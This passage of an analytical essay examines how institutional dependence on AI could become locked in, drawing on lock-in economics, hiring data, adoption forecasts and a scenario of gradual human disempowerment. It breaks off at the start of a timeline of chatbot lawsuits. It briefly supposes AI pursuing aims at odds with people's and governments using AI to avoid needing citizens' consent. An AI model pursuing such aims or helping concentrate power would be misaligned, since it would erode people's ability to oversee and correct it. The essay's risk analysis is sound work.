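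Few firms would agree to a study that could assign them to work without AI, since they might lose business to their competitors. Firms that already use AI would have to stop if assigned to that group, and the most dependent would have the strongest reason to refuse. The firms that volunteered would therefore tend to be those that find it easiest to manage without AI.

An institution's dependence on AI may not show in its ordinary results. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people tended to perform better with AI help than they would without it. A manager who judges staff by their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate how well a whole department would do without AI.

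Colonoscopy is an unusually favorable case for showing harm because hospitals had reasons to record work done without AI. The Polish centers were taking part in a trial that assigned some procedures to be done without AI, and Norway has a national registry of colonoscopy quality. Few law firms or tax offices have anything comparable. To learn whether it could still work without AI, a tax office would have to switch the system off for a few weeks and have its remaining staff assess returns themselves, which becomes more disruptive the longer the office has relied on it.

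## How delegation to AI could become hard to reverse

An office that cannot manage a few weeks without its AI system would find it much harder to give the system up for good. Premise 4 holds that many organizations will reach that position before a correction as slow as tobacco control could help them. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how people get stuck with a technology, and their work helps show which kinds of lock-in a government can undo.

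### What lock-in means

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers keep to one side, the better that side becomes for everyone else. Once one side is far enough ahead, all drivers join it, even if the other would have been better. Arthur called this *increasing returns*, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it.

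In his model, people choose between technologies A and B one after another, in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each earlier adopter adds to a technology's value. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if

(A's lead in adopters) × (value added per adopter) > (strength of the preference for B)

Suppose people value the option they prefer, A or B, by an extra 10 points, and each adopter adds 1 point to an option's value. When A is 11 adopters ahead, it is worth 1 point more than B even to people who prefer B, so everyone chooses A from then on and its lead keeps growing. A 2-point subsidy for B would win back the people who prefer it at that moment, but once A is 50 adopters ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 40 points. A small tax or subsidy that works early can therefore be too small to work later.

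Increasing returns do not always lead to lock-in. Arthur notes that two competing technologies can both survive if the benefits of further adoption level off. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because the less efficient one could handle a wider range of cotton. People and AI might share work in the same way if people stay better at unusual cases.

The QWERTY keyboard is a well-known example of lock-in. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, recounts how Christopher Sholes arranged the keys to stop an early typewriter from jamming. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and newer designs soon made the arrangement unnecessary. But touch typing appeared late in that decade, and typists learned it on QWERTY from the start. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY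 too.

David gives three reasons why a keyboard layout became hard to replace. Typists' skills had to match the machine, the system became cheaper to use as it spread, and trained typists could not easily switch to another layout. Manufacturers could move the keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. In an office that has delegated its work to AI, the hardest thing to change is the staff's lack of skill, so by the same reasoning the office has reason to keep the AI.

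### Whether QWERTY was a mistake

David believed that a keyboard patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s was much better than QWERTY. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence for this. David had cited wartime U.S. Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. According to Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), 14 typists retrained on Dvorak became 75 percent faster, while 18 given more training on QWERTY became 28 percent faster. But the Navy calculated the two groups' speeds differently, which reduced the QWERTY gain, and Dvorak himself reportedly ran the experiment. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) also calls QWERTY's supposed inefficiency a misconception.

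If QWERTY was about as good as its rivals, typists kept it because they had little reason to change. David's three causes could still trap people in a bad choice, but QWERTY, his main example, doesn't show this happening.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, separate three claims that people often confuse. A choice can persist without doing harm, like the side on which someone parts their hair. A choice can turn out to be regrettable and costly to change, even though nobody could have known this when making it. Or a choice can persist even though a feasible alternative would be worth more than the cost of changing. They count only the third case as a market failure and find no good evidence of it in private markets.

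Premise 4 can be true without a market failure. A society that regrets its dependence on AI but cannot feasibly undo it is locked in, even if every decision along the way was reasonable. Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that extinct turtles will not reappear when shells become useful again, whereas drivers who give up large engines can go back to them. Society can likewise go back to human casework as long as somebody can still teach it.

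How much a law can help people who regret a choice depends on why they stay with it. Sometimes they would all gain by switching together, but each would lose by switching alone. A government can solve that problem by making everyone switch at once, as Sweden did in 1967 when it moved from driving on the left to driving on the right. In other cases, switching would take more money and effort than it is worth even if everyone did it together. A law can force that change, but it would still be expensive and difficult.

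### Changing supplier and giving up AI

A company can also become locked in to one supplier, but that is usually easier to escape. Reason lists several dominant computer products that users abandoned. For example, they left the operating system CP/M for DOS, and then DOS for Windows. Several companies sell similar AI systems, so a law firm that dislikes Claude can switch to Gemini. Anyone can also download and run the "open-weight" models that some developers release. Switching is harder if the firm has connected one supplier's system to all its records, but regulators could require suppliers to make those connections transferable.

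After the move, the law firm depends on AI as much as before. Easy switching may even deepen this dependence. When rival typewriter makers adopted QWERTY, customers could leave Remington, the original manufacturer, more easily, but the keyboard became harder to replace. Likewise, a hospital that can replace its AI supplier overnight has less reason to employ doctors who can work without AI. Easy switching is sensible protection against the failure of one company, but it does not help if all the systems share a fault or if the public later decides that doctors should do the work.

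### How rivals force each other to delegate

Suppose two bookkeeping firms each charge $500 a month. One hands most of its work to AI and cuts its price to $300. The other can do the same, find customers who will pay extra for human bookkeepers, or close. Its owner may believe that everyone would be better off if neither firm had delegated, but she cannot make that happen by refusing to delegate on her own.

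Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to reduce human checking. A firm whose staff review every AI decision will be slower than one whose staff review none. Regulation adds to the pressure, because employers of people must pay payroll taxes and obey minimum-wage and safety laws, while few equivalent requirements apply to AI.

A rule that bound both bookkeepers could remove much of this pressure, at least within one country. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that competition would overpower people's interest in keeping control, because governments can regulate companies and the few companies and states that lead in AI could coordinate. It is reasonable to hope that AI developers could do this, but thousands of bookkeepers cannot negotiate with one another and would need a government to act for them. The pressure also varies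 by field. Tax offices and courts have no competitors, though their budgets could still push them to delegate.

### Who trains the beginners

David observed that businesses had little reason to teach typing, because a typist could take the skill to another employer. Companies that hire junior accountants face the same problem. They accept a beginner's slow early years partly because the beginner does useful simple work. If AI does that work, each company has less reason to hire beginners, although the profession will still need experienced people in twenty years.

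Kulveit and colleagues add that this can start before AI is good enough to do the job, an effect they call "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to take over translation may decide not to study it, and a shortage of translators then gives companies another reason to use AI.

The strongest evidence that this has begun comes from the records of the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used them to track employment in occupations with different degrees of exposure to AI. After AI tools spread, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to other workers, even after accounting for how individual firms were doing. Employment among experienced workers remained stable. The declines were concentrated where AI replaces labor rather than assists it. An update, *No Widespread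 Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), put the gap at 19 percent but found no general loss of jobs.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that had adopted AI. This was mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors, not because more juniors left. Slower hiring is worse for the supply of skills than layoffs are, because a laid-off bookkeeper still knows how to keep books, while someone who never gets a first job may never learn.

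Other economists doubt that AI is responsible:

- Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found little sign in job advertisements of a separate decline caused by AI.
- The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* reports no reduction in advertisements at firms or in industries that use more AI. It counted all jobs together, however, so it could have missed losses among beginners that other hiring offset.
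- The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points to seasonal jobs for teenagers, where hiring slowed even in sectors that AI barely affects.

Young people suffer most in any hiring slowdown because more of them are looking for a first job. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the slowdown to AI. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain starting in 2022. That is very early for ChatGPT, released at the end of November that year, to have changed how companies hire.

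*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a relative decline in a national household survey too, but the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates. The evidence shows that young workers in exposed jobs have fared worse than others, but not how much of the difference AI caused.

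A decline of this size would not cut off the supply of skilled people, even if AI caused all of it. A profession of 1,000 people with forty-year careers needs 25 beginners a year to stay the same size. If it hired 19 percent fewer from now on, it would shrink to about 810 people over forty years. That is still plenty to teach the next generation, provided the beginners it hires learn to work without AI.

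### Work that only AI can do

Organizations can also become unable to go back because they have changed the work itself. Arthur observed that users adapt themselves and their other equipment to a technology until better alternatives can't get started. He cites the undersized freight wagons on British railways, which the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked in 1915. A railway that wanted bigger wagons might also have needed changes to sidings, loading equipment and customers' yards.

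An insurance company that uses AI for claims might promise customers an answer within a minute, store records in a form people cannot easily read, and write policies with thousands of conditions. Restoring its old claims department would not be enough, because no group of people could do the new work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that laws could change in a similar way, becoming so complex that citizens need AI to deal with them, much as they now need lawyers.

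The amount of work also tends to grow when AI makes it easier. If AI can write a tax appeal in seconds, more taxpayers will appeal, and the tax office will need AI to answer them. To return to human caseworkers, the office would have to reduce the number of appeals or hire many more people than it once employed.

### What it would cost to bring people back

An invented office shows how these costs might add up. All the figures are illustrative. The office employs 100 caseworkers at $60,000 a year each. It then brings in AI, dismisses 80 of them, keeps 20 for difficult cases and stops hiring. Suppose that:

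- 5 percent of the remaining caseworkers retire each year.
- 20 percent of the dismissed caseworkers become unavailable each year because they retire, settle into other careers or forget too much.
- A former caseworker who returns needs three months of paid retraining, which costs $15,000.
- A beginner needs two years of paid training, and one experienced caseworker can teach five beginners full time. Each beginner therefore costs $144,000 to train, including a fifth of the teacher's pay.

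The AI system keeps handling cases until the new staff are ready.

| Office decides to return after | Caseworkers still employed | Former caseworkers available | Beginners needed | Cost of retraining | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18 | 51 | 31 | $5.2 million | 2 years |
| 5 years | 15 | 26 | 59 | $8.9 million | 2 years |
| 15 years | 9 | 3 | 88 | $12.7 million | 4 years |

Returning the work to people takes longer after 15 years of delegation because 12 experienced people can teach only 60 beginners at a time. While all 12 are teaching, nobody is left to check the AI system.

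These costs are high but not prohibitive. The office saved $4.8 million a year in wages by dismissing 80 people, so retraining after 15 years would cost less than three years of those savings. The larger, permanent expense would be roughly $5 million a year in additional wages, minus whatever the office had been spending on AI. A public office could afford this if voters thought human caseworkers were worth it, but a private company probably couldn't if its rivals still used AI.

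Growth in the number of cases changes the result much more than the loss of skill. If the caseload has grown fivefold after 15 years, the office needs 500 caseworkers. Retraining then takes six years and costs about $70 million, and the additional wages are about $29 million a year.

The example also assumes that some experienced caseworkers remain. If every similar office had dismissed its entire staff 30 years earlier, there might be nobody to teach the first beginners. AI could perhaps teach them if it were built like the tutoring version in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues. A good AI teacher would make lost skills much easier to recover. That is a serious reason to doubt that lost skills alone will cause lock-in, although an AI teacher would not reverse the fivefold increase in cases.

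### Who would defend the arrangement

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, Jedlička (2026) expects an "AI-loyalist" bloc to form. It would include people who work for AI companies, firms that build and supply data centers, and other businesses that need AI to keep expanding.

Governments could have a larger stake in AI than they had in tobacco. Most now depend heavily on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did much of the work, more of the revenue would come from AI companies' profits, and any limit on AI would reduce the government's budget. They compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can pay less attention to their citizens because they need less from them. The effect isn't automatic, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

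Governments also have reasons to use AI for their own work. It could process applications more cheaply than officials do, and governments may adopt it to keep their armies from falling behind those of their rivals. Some rulers may also value AI's obedience. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that replaced them with machines would no longer need their consent. A government that used AI to draft laws, estimate their effects and enforce them would need AI even to carry out a decision to use less of it.

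### From the economy to culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues connect these mechanisms in their argument about gradual disempowerment. They start from the claim that the economy, culture and government serve people reasonably well partly because all three need people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers.

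The argument then proceeds in steps:

1. AI replaces workers, so people earn a smaller share of income and have less influence over what companies produce.
2. Companies that profit from AI use their growing wealth to lobby governments and shape public opinion.
3. AI produces more of the news, entertainment and companionship that form people's opinions, and living without it becomes socially costly.
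4. Governments draw more of their revenue from AI and use it for administration and policing, so they have less need of citizens' cooperation.
5. Governments and public opinion then favor further automation, and the cycle starts again.

One remedy, taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income, would let people keep buying what they need but make them depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues say such a process could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, even if people remained materially comfortable.

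*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to the first step, arguing that even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies, land and shares, and the income from AI would go to those owners. Its author expects power to become concentrated in a small group and finds it much less plausible that everyone would lose it. This is a good objection to the claim that all humanity would be disempowered, but it gives little reassurance to people who own almost nothing, and they are the ones who would need political influence to win a correction.

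Jedlička objects that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the problem but almost none that slows it. People who lose jobs or status tend to organize. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better able to organize than earlier workers were. But the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, so resistance does not guarantee a correction.

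The historical record gives the argument only limited support. Labor's share of American income stayed roughly constant through more than a century of mechanization, so Kulveit and colleagues have to argue that AI will be different because it can replace nearly all kinds of thinking. The hiring data do not show this happening yet. Each step in the argument is plausible, but the conclusion holds only if every step happens and no strong reaction interrupts them.

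### Whether dependence would weaken the power to correct it

Smoking damaged people's lungs but not their ability to investigate smoking. AI dependence could weaken people's ability to correct it, because they use AI for the work involved. A newspaper that has AI write its routine stories may train fewer reporters, and then have nobody who can investigate an AI company. A regulator that relies on AI to summarize evidence may lose the officials who could spot a bad summary. Voters may also rely on chatbots for advice about proposed limits on chatbots.

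In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) calls the loss of cultural influence "self-concealing" because culture shapes what people want. People notice when they can't find work, but if AI gradually changed their values, they might not feel that they had lost anything. Sahoo concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations would not be enough, and that governments should act before the change occurs.

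This argument is hard to test because it treats a lack of complaints as compatible with serious harm. Sahoo proposes measuring, among other things, how much widely consumed culture people still create and how often they talk to one another instead of to AI. Those figures could reveal a change that nobody had noticed, but they couldn't show that it was bad. In experiments, people solved fewer problems just after losing access to AI, but no experiment has shown a newsroom, a regulator or an electorate becoming less able to recognize a problem.

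*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic partly because it expects people whom AI exploits to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who flourish. That might discourage people from giving up their friends for a companion chatbot. It is less likely to prevent the loss of skills, because a lawyer who delegates everything may look more successful than her colleagues for as long as the AI performs well. Copying can also be slow, as it was when British doctors gave up smoking and other British men did not quickly follow.

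The same essay argues that people will understand a gradual problem better as it develops and can use powerful AI to help solve it. AI could analyze millions of patient records for signs of deskilling, or draft and compare several possible laws in a day. Tobacco control never had this advantage, which could shorten a correction considerably. But the essay assumes that the AI does not pursue aims seriously at odds with what people want. Officials would also have to judge the AI's advice about limiting AI, so at least some of them would need to be able to work without it.

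The history of tobacco also gives some reason for optimism. Smoking declined despite its political and financial defenders, so AI's defenders could lose as well. But a newspaper that gave up cigarette advertising could still report the news, and a hospital that banned smoking could still treat its patients. Reversing delegation to AI could be harder because institutions might have to replace a missing workforce or rebuild the work of an office, which tobacco control never required.

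Differences between countries may be the best safeguard. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If some countries kept training caseworkers, doctors and reporters to work without AI, the others could compare their own institutions with those countries' and find teachers there.

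## How soon dependence on AI could become entrenched

Countries that adopt AI slowly could preserve skills that faster adopters lose, but only while they remain behind. Nobody can yet measure how long that would last, because dependence on AI has not yet become entrenched in most kinds of work. Surveys of AI use suggest how early this might happen, and the slow spread of earlier technologies suggests how late it might.

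### How many people and firms use AI

In May 2026, 65 percent of American adults said they had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025, according to *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026). A month earlier, Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) put weekly use at 50 percent. Use is unlikely to have grown that much in a few weeks, so most of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters worded their questions and found their respondents.

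Daily use is more informative than weekly use, because someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts as a weekly user. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) puts adoption at 62 percent of adults in May 2026, with a quarter of those users, or about 16 percent of adults, using AI every day. A Pew survey covered by Good Morning America puts daily chatbot use higher, at 24 percent.

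Polls by the research group Epoch AI show the steepest growth. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. Later polls cannot extend this comparison exactly because the highest answer respondents can now choose is "5 or more days", according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

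Figures for work are less clear. The Stanford lab cites two surveys in which the use of generative AI at work is still rising toward 50 percent, and a third in which it has fallen. Senior executives surveyed in seven countries between May and July 2026 expected little growth in the number of firms using AI. A net 4 percent of firms expected to start using AI within three years, and in most of the countries firms forecast a fall in the adoption of generative AI. But these forecasts count how many firms use AI, not how much of their work it does, so a company that begins with one chatbot subscription and later hands its whole billing department to AI counts as a single adopter throughout.

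None of these surveys measures dependence, which would require finding out what people and firms can still do without AI. Rainie and Anderson's survey comes closest, with 39 percent of users saying they were growing overly dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. That shows a widespread worry, but it doesn't test ability. Another indirect measure is how often people use AI instead of hiring someone. Only 4.5 percent of respondents reported doing so in Census data from June 2025, cited in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*.

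### Software and the supply of agents

Delegation has gone furthest in software, especially at the companies that build AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90 percent of its own code. This figure does not show who decided what to build, or whether Anthropic's engineers could take over if they had to.

OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision. Emberson values this use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so the figure measures how much AI the researchers consume, not how much useful work they get from it. A year of monthly doubling would multiply use about 4,000 times, so the pace can't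 last long. But the growth shows that even experts who already used these tools heavily were still finding more work to hand over.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its forecasters try to predict when such an AI will arrive, so they do not think it exists yet. A company at that point would depend on AI but would not necessarily be locked in, since it could still hire engineers from elsewhere.

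A shortage of computing power probably won't keep delegation slow for long. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li estimates for Epoch AI that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could support grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The growth rates differ because running an agent also depends on a chip's memory and on how fast chips exchange data.

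Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The estimate measures capacity, and Li and Bye leave open whether anyone will want that many agents. An hour of an agent's work may also be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

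Prices are falling as well. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes research showing that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped about 47 percent per quarter over three years, or roughly thirteenfold a year. A task too expensive to delegate today may therefore be cheap to delegate in two years. If delegation takes decades, the reason must be something other than the supply or price of AI.

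### Why adoption might take decades

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually, and expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* mainly argues that three things happen at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into applications, and people and organizations adopt those applications. Narayanan's slides on the paper divide the last step into early adoption by individuals and later adaptation by society. For example, a model might learn to spot tumors in a month. Building a product that works with a hospital's scanners could take two years, and teaching radiologists when to trust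 it could take several more. Changing how the hospital assigns staff, bills insurers and answers for mistakes might take another decade.

Adoption is slowest where errors are dangerous. Prospect describes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of hospital systems meant to predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which often fail in practice. Self-driving cars took much longer than expected because streets are full of unusual situations. Even after a product can handle 99 percent of cases, handling the rest may take years.

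Even where AI is safe to use, people need time to change their habits. The essay cites a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer did, measured by hours of use.

In September 2025 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology answered critics of the paper of the same name. It argued that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight without many of them using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who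 consulted a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing over their decisions to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that adoption has probably become slightly faster, because people can now get new AI tools immediately, without first buying expensive equipment. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI becomes able to improve its own design repeatedly. They also reject the label of skeptics and consider their expectations for AI's effect on labor fairly aggressive by economists' standards.

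If they are right, society has decades to notice and correct harmful dependence in hospitals and courts. But institutions that are slow to adopt a technology are also slow to give it up. One of their examples of slow adoption is air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the harm from failing to modernize it has become obvious. It is equally an example of an institution stuck with old technology that nearly everyone would like to replace. A court system that took thirty years to adopt AI might need another thirty to stop using it.

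### The replies, and the evidence of 2026

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of this. It judges Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. Its main objection is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about how different AI is from earlier inventions. That objection matters for many debates about AI, but how soon dependence becomes entrenched depends on the institutions.

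Two of its other objections bear more directly on timing. It compares AI to search engines, social media and smartphones, which took years to take off, rather than to the personal computer. It also points out that surveys of individuals miss AI that runs inside companies' own systems, where some of the heaviest use occurs. For example, an insurance clerk may truthfully tell a pollster that she never uses AI, even though an AI system sorted the claims on her desk.

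The same reply cites chess as a warning. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which people teamed up with computers, and he argued that such teams beat the best computer alone. By about 2013 the person no longer contributed anything. If other work follows this path, the human checkers who are valuable today could become an expense that employers want to cut. It is somewhat reassuring that people still learn to play chess well, but they do so because they enjoy it, and enjoyment is less likely to keep people learning tax assessment.

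The blogger Scott Alexander, a coauthor of the scenario *AI 2027*, objects for a different reason, because he expects AI to speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up identifies this as his main disagreement with them. They reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology, such as laws and the habits of organizations. The acceleration was still incomplete by October 2026. Stewart reports that the short answer from a new Epoch AI test of whether AI can automate AI research was "not yet".

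The 2026 data partly support each side. Some executives expect little new adoption, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. So does Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but only "early and mixed" evidence for the whole economy. The doubling of near-daily use within months is harder to reconcile with gradual change in habits. So is the share of Claude Code's programming that it does itself, since the original essay stressed how much of a software product people still had to code by hand.

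Use of the "thinking" models, which the essay gives as an example, has since risen dramatically, once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think at length. Users did not have to learn anything. This suggests that a product change can quickly remove barriers of habit or inconvenience. Barriers from law, liability or physical danger are likely to last much longer, so the essay's timescale is more convincing for surgery than for programming.

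### Forecasts and the year 2076

Forecasts of AI's abilities provide a rough check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel when most of its members would agree that AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks. The AI had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

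The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 2047.

A fifty-year correction that began in 2026 would end in

2026 + 50 = 2076

which is 26 years after the experts' median date. Even allowing for the chance that such AI never arrives this century, the experts' answers imply a probability by 2065 of about

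0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

This figure is only approximate because it is the product of the median answers to two questions. Still, by the experts' estimates, if a correction took as long as tobacco control, AI would probably be able to do almost any desk job better than most professionals by the time the correction was complete.

The panel's forecast dates may be too late. The panel also predicts results on a benchmark run by the research group METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by the hours a human expert would need. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Experts also disagree widely, so 2050 is best read as the middle of a very wide range. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues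 (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

The calculation also leaves out the difference between AI being able to do a job and people being locked into depending on it. Lock-in could come before AI reaches the panel's standard, because an employer can stop training beginners as soon as AI handles the simple work. It could also come long afterward, if laws require people to keep doing certain jobs. An AI could meet the standard while costing five times as much as a person, and few employers would choose it at that price. At the recent rate of price decline, that cost disadvantage would disappear in about eight months.

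The second point left out is that a correction has effects before it is complete. The next table applies the history of smoking to AI, with 2026 in place of 1950.

| Stage in the decline of smoking | Years after 1950 | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| American cigarette consumption per adult stops rising | 13 | 2039 |
| British doctors halve their smoking | 18 | 2044 |
| American smoking begins its steady decline | 22 | 2048 |
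| American smoking has halved | about 50 | 2076 |

On this schedule, dependence would stop growing in 2039 but would not start falling steadily until 2048. A correction as fast as the British doctors' would be at least half complete by 2050. The 2026 starting date is optimistic for many kinds of work, because strong evidence of harm so far covers mainly students who copy answers.

Retirement sets another deadline, which does not depend on forecasts of AI. A person who started work at 25 in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, will be 65 in 2062, so nearly everyone who learned a profession before chatbots will have retired by then. A fifty-year correction that began in 2026 would not end until 2076. Unless professions keep teaching beginners to work without AI, almost nobody left in them by that time would remember how.

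In the same survey, 73 percent of the experts thought AI would make Americans better at solving problems over the next twenty years, and 58 percent thought it would make them better at difficult decisions. Among the public, the figures were 49 and 37 percent. These answers do not rule out dependence, because people could become better at solving problems with AI while becoming worse at solving them alone. But they do suggest that many informed people would consider the gain worth the loss.

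### Which kinds of work could lock in first

How soon dependence on AI becomes entrenched depends on how fast people delegate work to it and how hard it would be to go back. Work that is delegated quickly is not always hard to take back. Companies can hand customer service to AI quickly because most mistakes do little harm and a person can take over the difficult calls. But they can also train a new call-center worker in weeks. If the public came to insist on human service, companies could restore it at a considerable but predictable cost, unless the number of inquiries had grown enormously in the meantime.

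Software work can be handed to AI faster than people can take it back. Programmers can often test an AI's code within seconds, and they need no license to use it, but a new engineer takes years to train. As agents produce more code, the remaining engineers may also become responsible for programs that none of them has read. Banks and government offices with old, fragile systems will probably change more slowly than AI companies.

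Medicine has stronger safeguards against dependence on AI, but it would take longer to recover if those safeguards failed. Training a specialist takes ten years or more, so a hospital system that let its skills lapse could not rebuild them within one government's term. The legal constraints on doctors do not apply to patients, and the share using chatbots for medical advice was already 20 percent in the Pew survey. Patients may therefore come to rely on AI for medical judgment well before hospitals do.

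Courts are likely to be slowest to delegate their central task, since the law generally reserves a verdict for a judge or jury, but they may delegate reading and drafting sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that intense competition in legal services turns gains from AI into an arms race between the two sides. A judge swamped with AI-written filings may need AI to read them, and could lose control over much of the reasoning while still signing every judgment.

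It is hardest to predict when dependence on AI for companionship could become entrenched. Any user can stop tonight, and no profession has to be rebuilt. But users could lose their circle of friends, and one person cannot restore it if the others have also stopped going out. According to Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*, 4 percent of people in the Pew survey used AI for companionship and 10 percent for emotional support or advice. Those shares are small, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, so today's figures may be a poor guide to the next decade.

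The lock-in times in this table are rough judgments from these considerations, counted from 2026. The order is more reliable than the numbers.

| Domain | Speed of delegation | Difficulty of return | Rough lock-in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Fast | High | 10–20 years |
| Medicine | Slow | Very high | 25–40 years |
| Courts | Slow for verdicts, faster for reading and drafting | High | 30–50 years |
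| Customer service | Fast | Low | More than 30 years, if ever |
| Companionship | Uncertain | Low for one person, higher for a community | Too uncertain to estimate |

A fifty-year correction would come too late for software and medicine, and probably for courts. An eighteen-year correction, like that of the British doctors, would be early enough for medicine and courts if it began soon. Even that might be too slow for software, because engineers who learned to program without AI would by then be a shrinking minority in many firms, and those firms would have had that long to build systems that only AI can maintain.

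## How fast courts and legislatures have responded to AI chatbots

Even an eighteen-year correction might be too slow for software, so it matters whether courts and legislatures can now act faster than they did on tobacco. Their response to children's use of chatbots is the best test so far. New York and California passed laws within two years of the death that led to the best-known early lawsuit, whereas the United States took 16 years after the 1950 cancer studies to put a warning on cigarette packs. But the chatbot laws mostly protect young people and users in crisis, and they would do little about dependence on AI at work.

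### From the first lawsuit to the first laws

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters or real people. His mother sued the company and Google that October. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), she alleged that the chatbots had presented themselves to him as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. The companies argued that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway found that they had not explained why the output counts as speech and let most of the claims go ahead.

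| Date | Event | Months after Setzer's death |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues Character.AI and Google | 8 |
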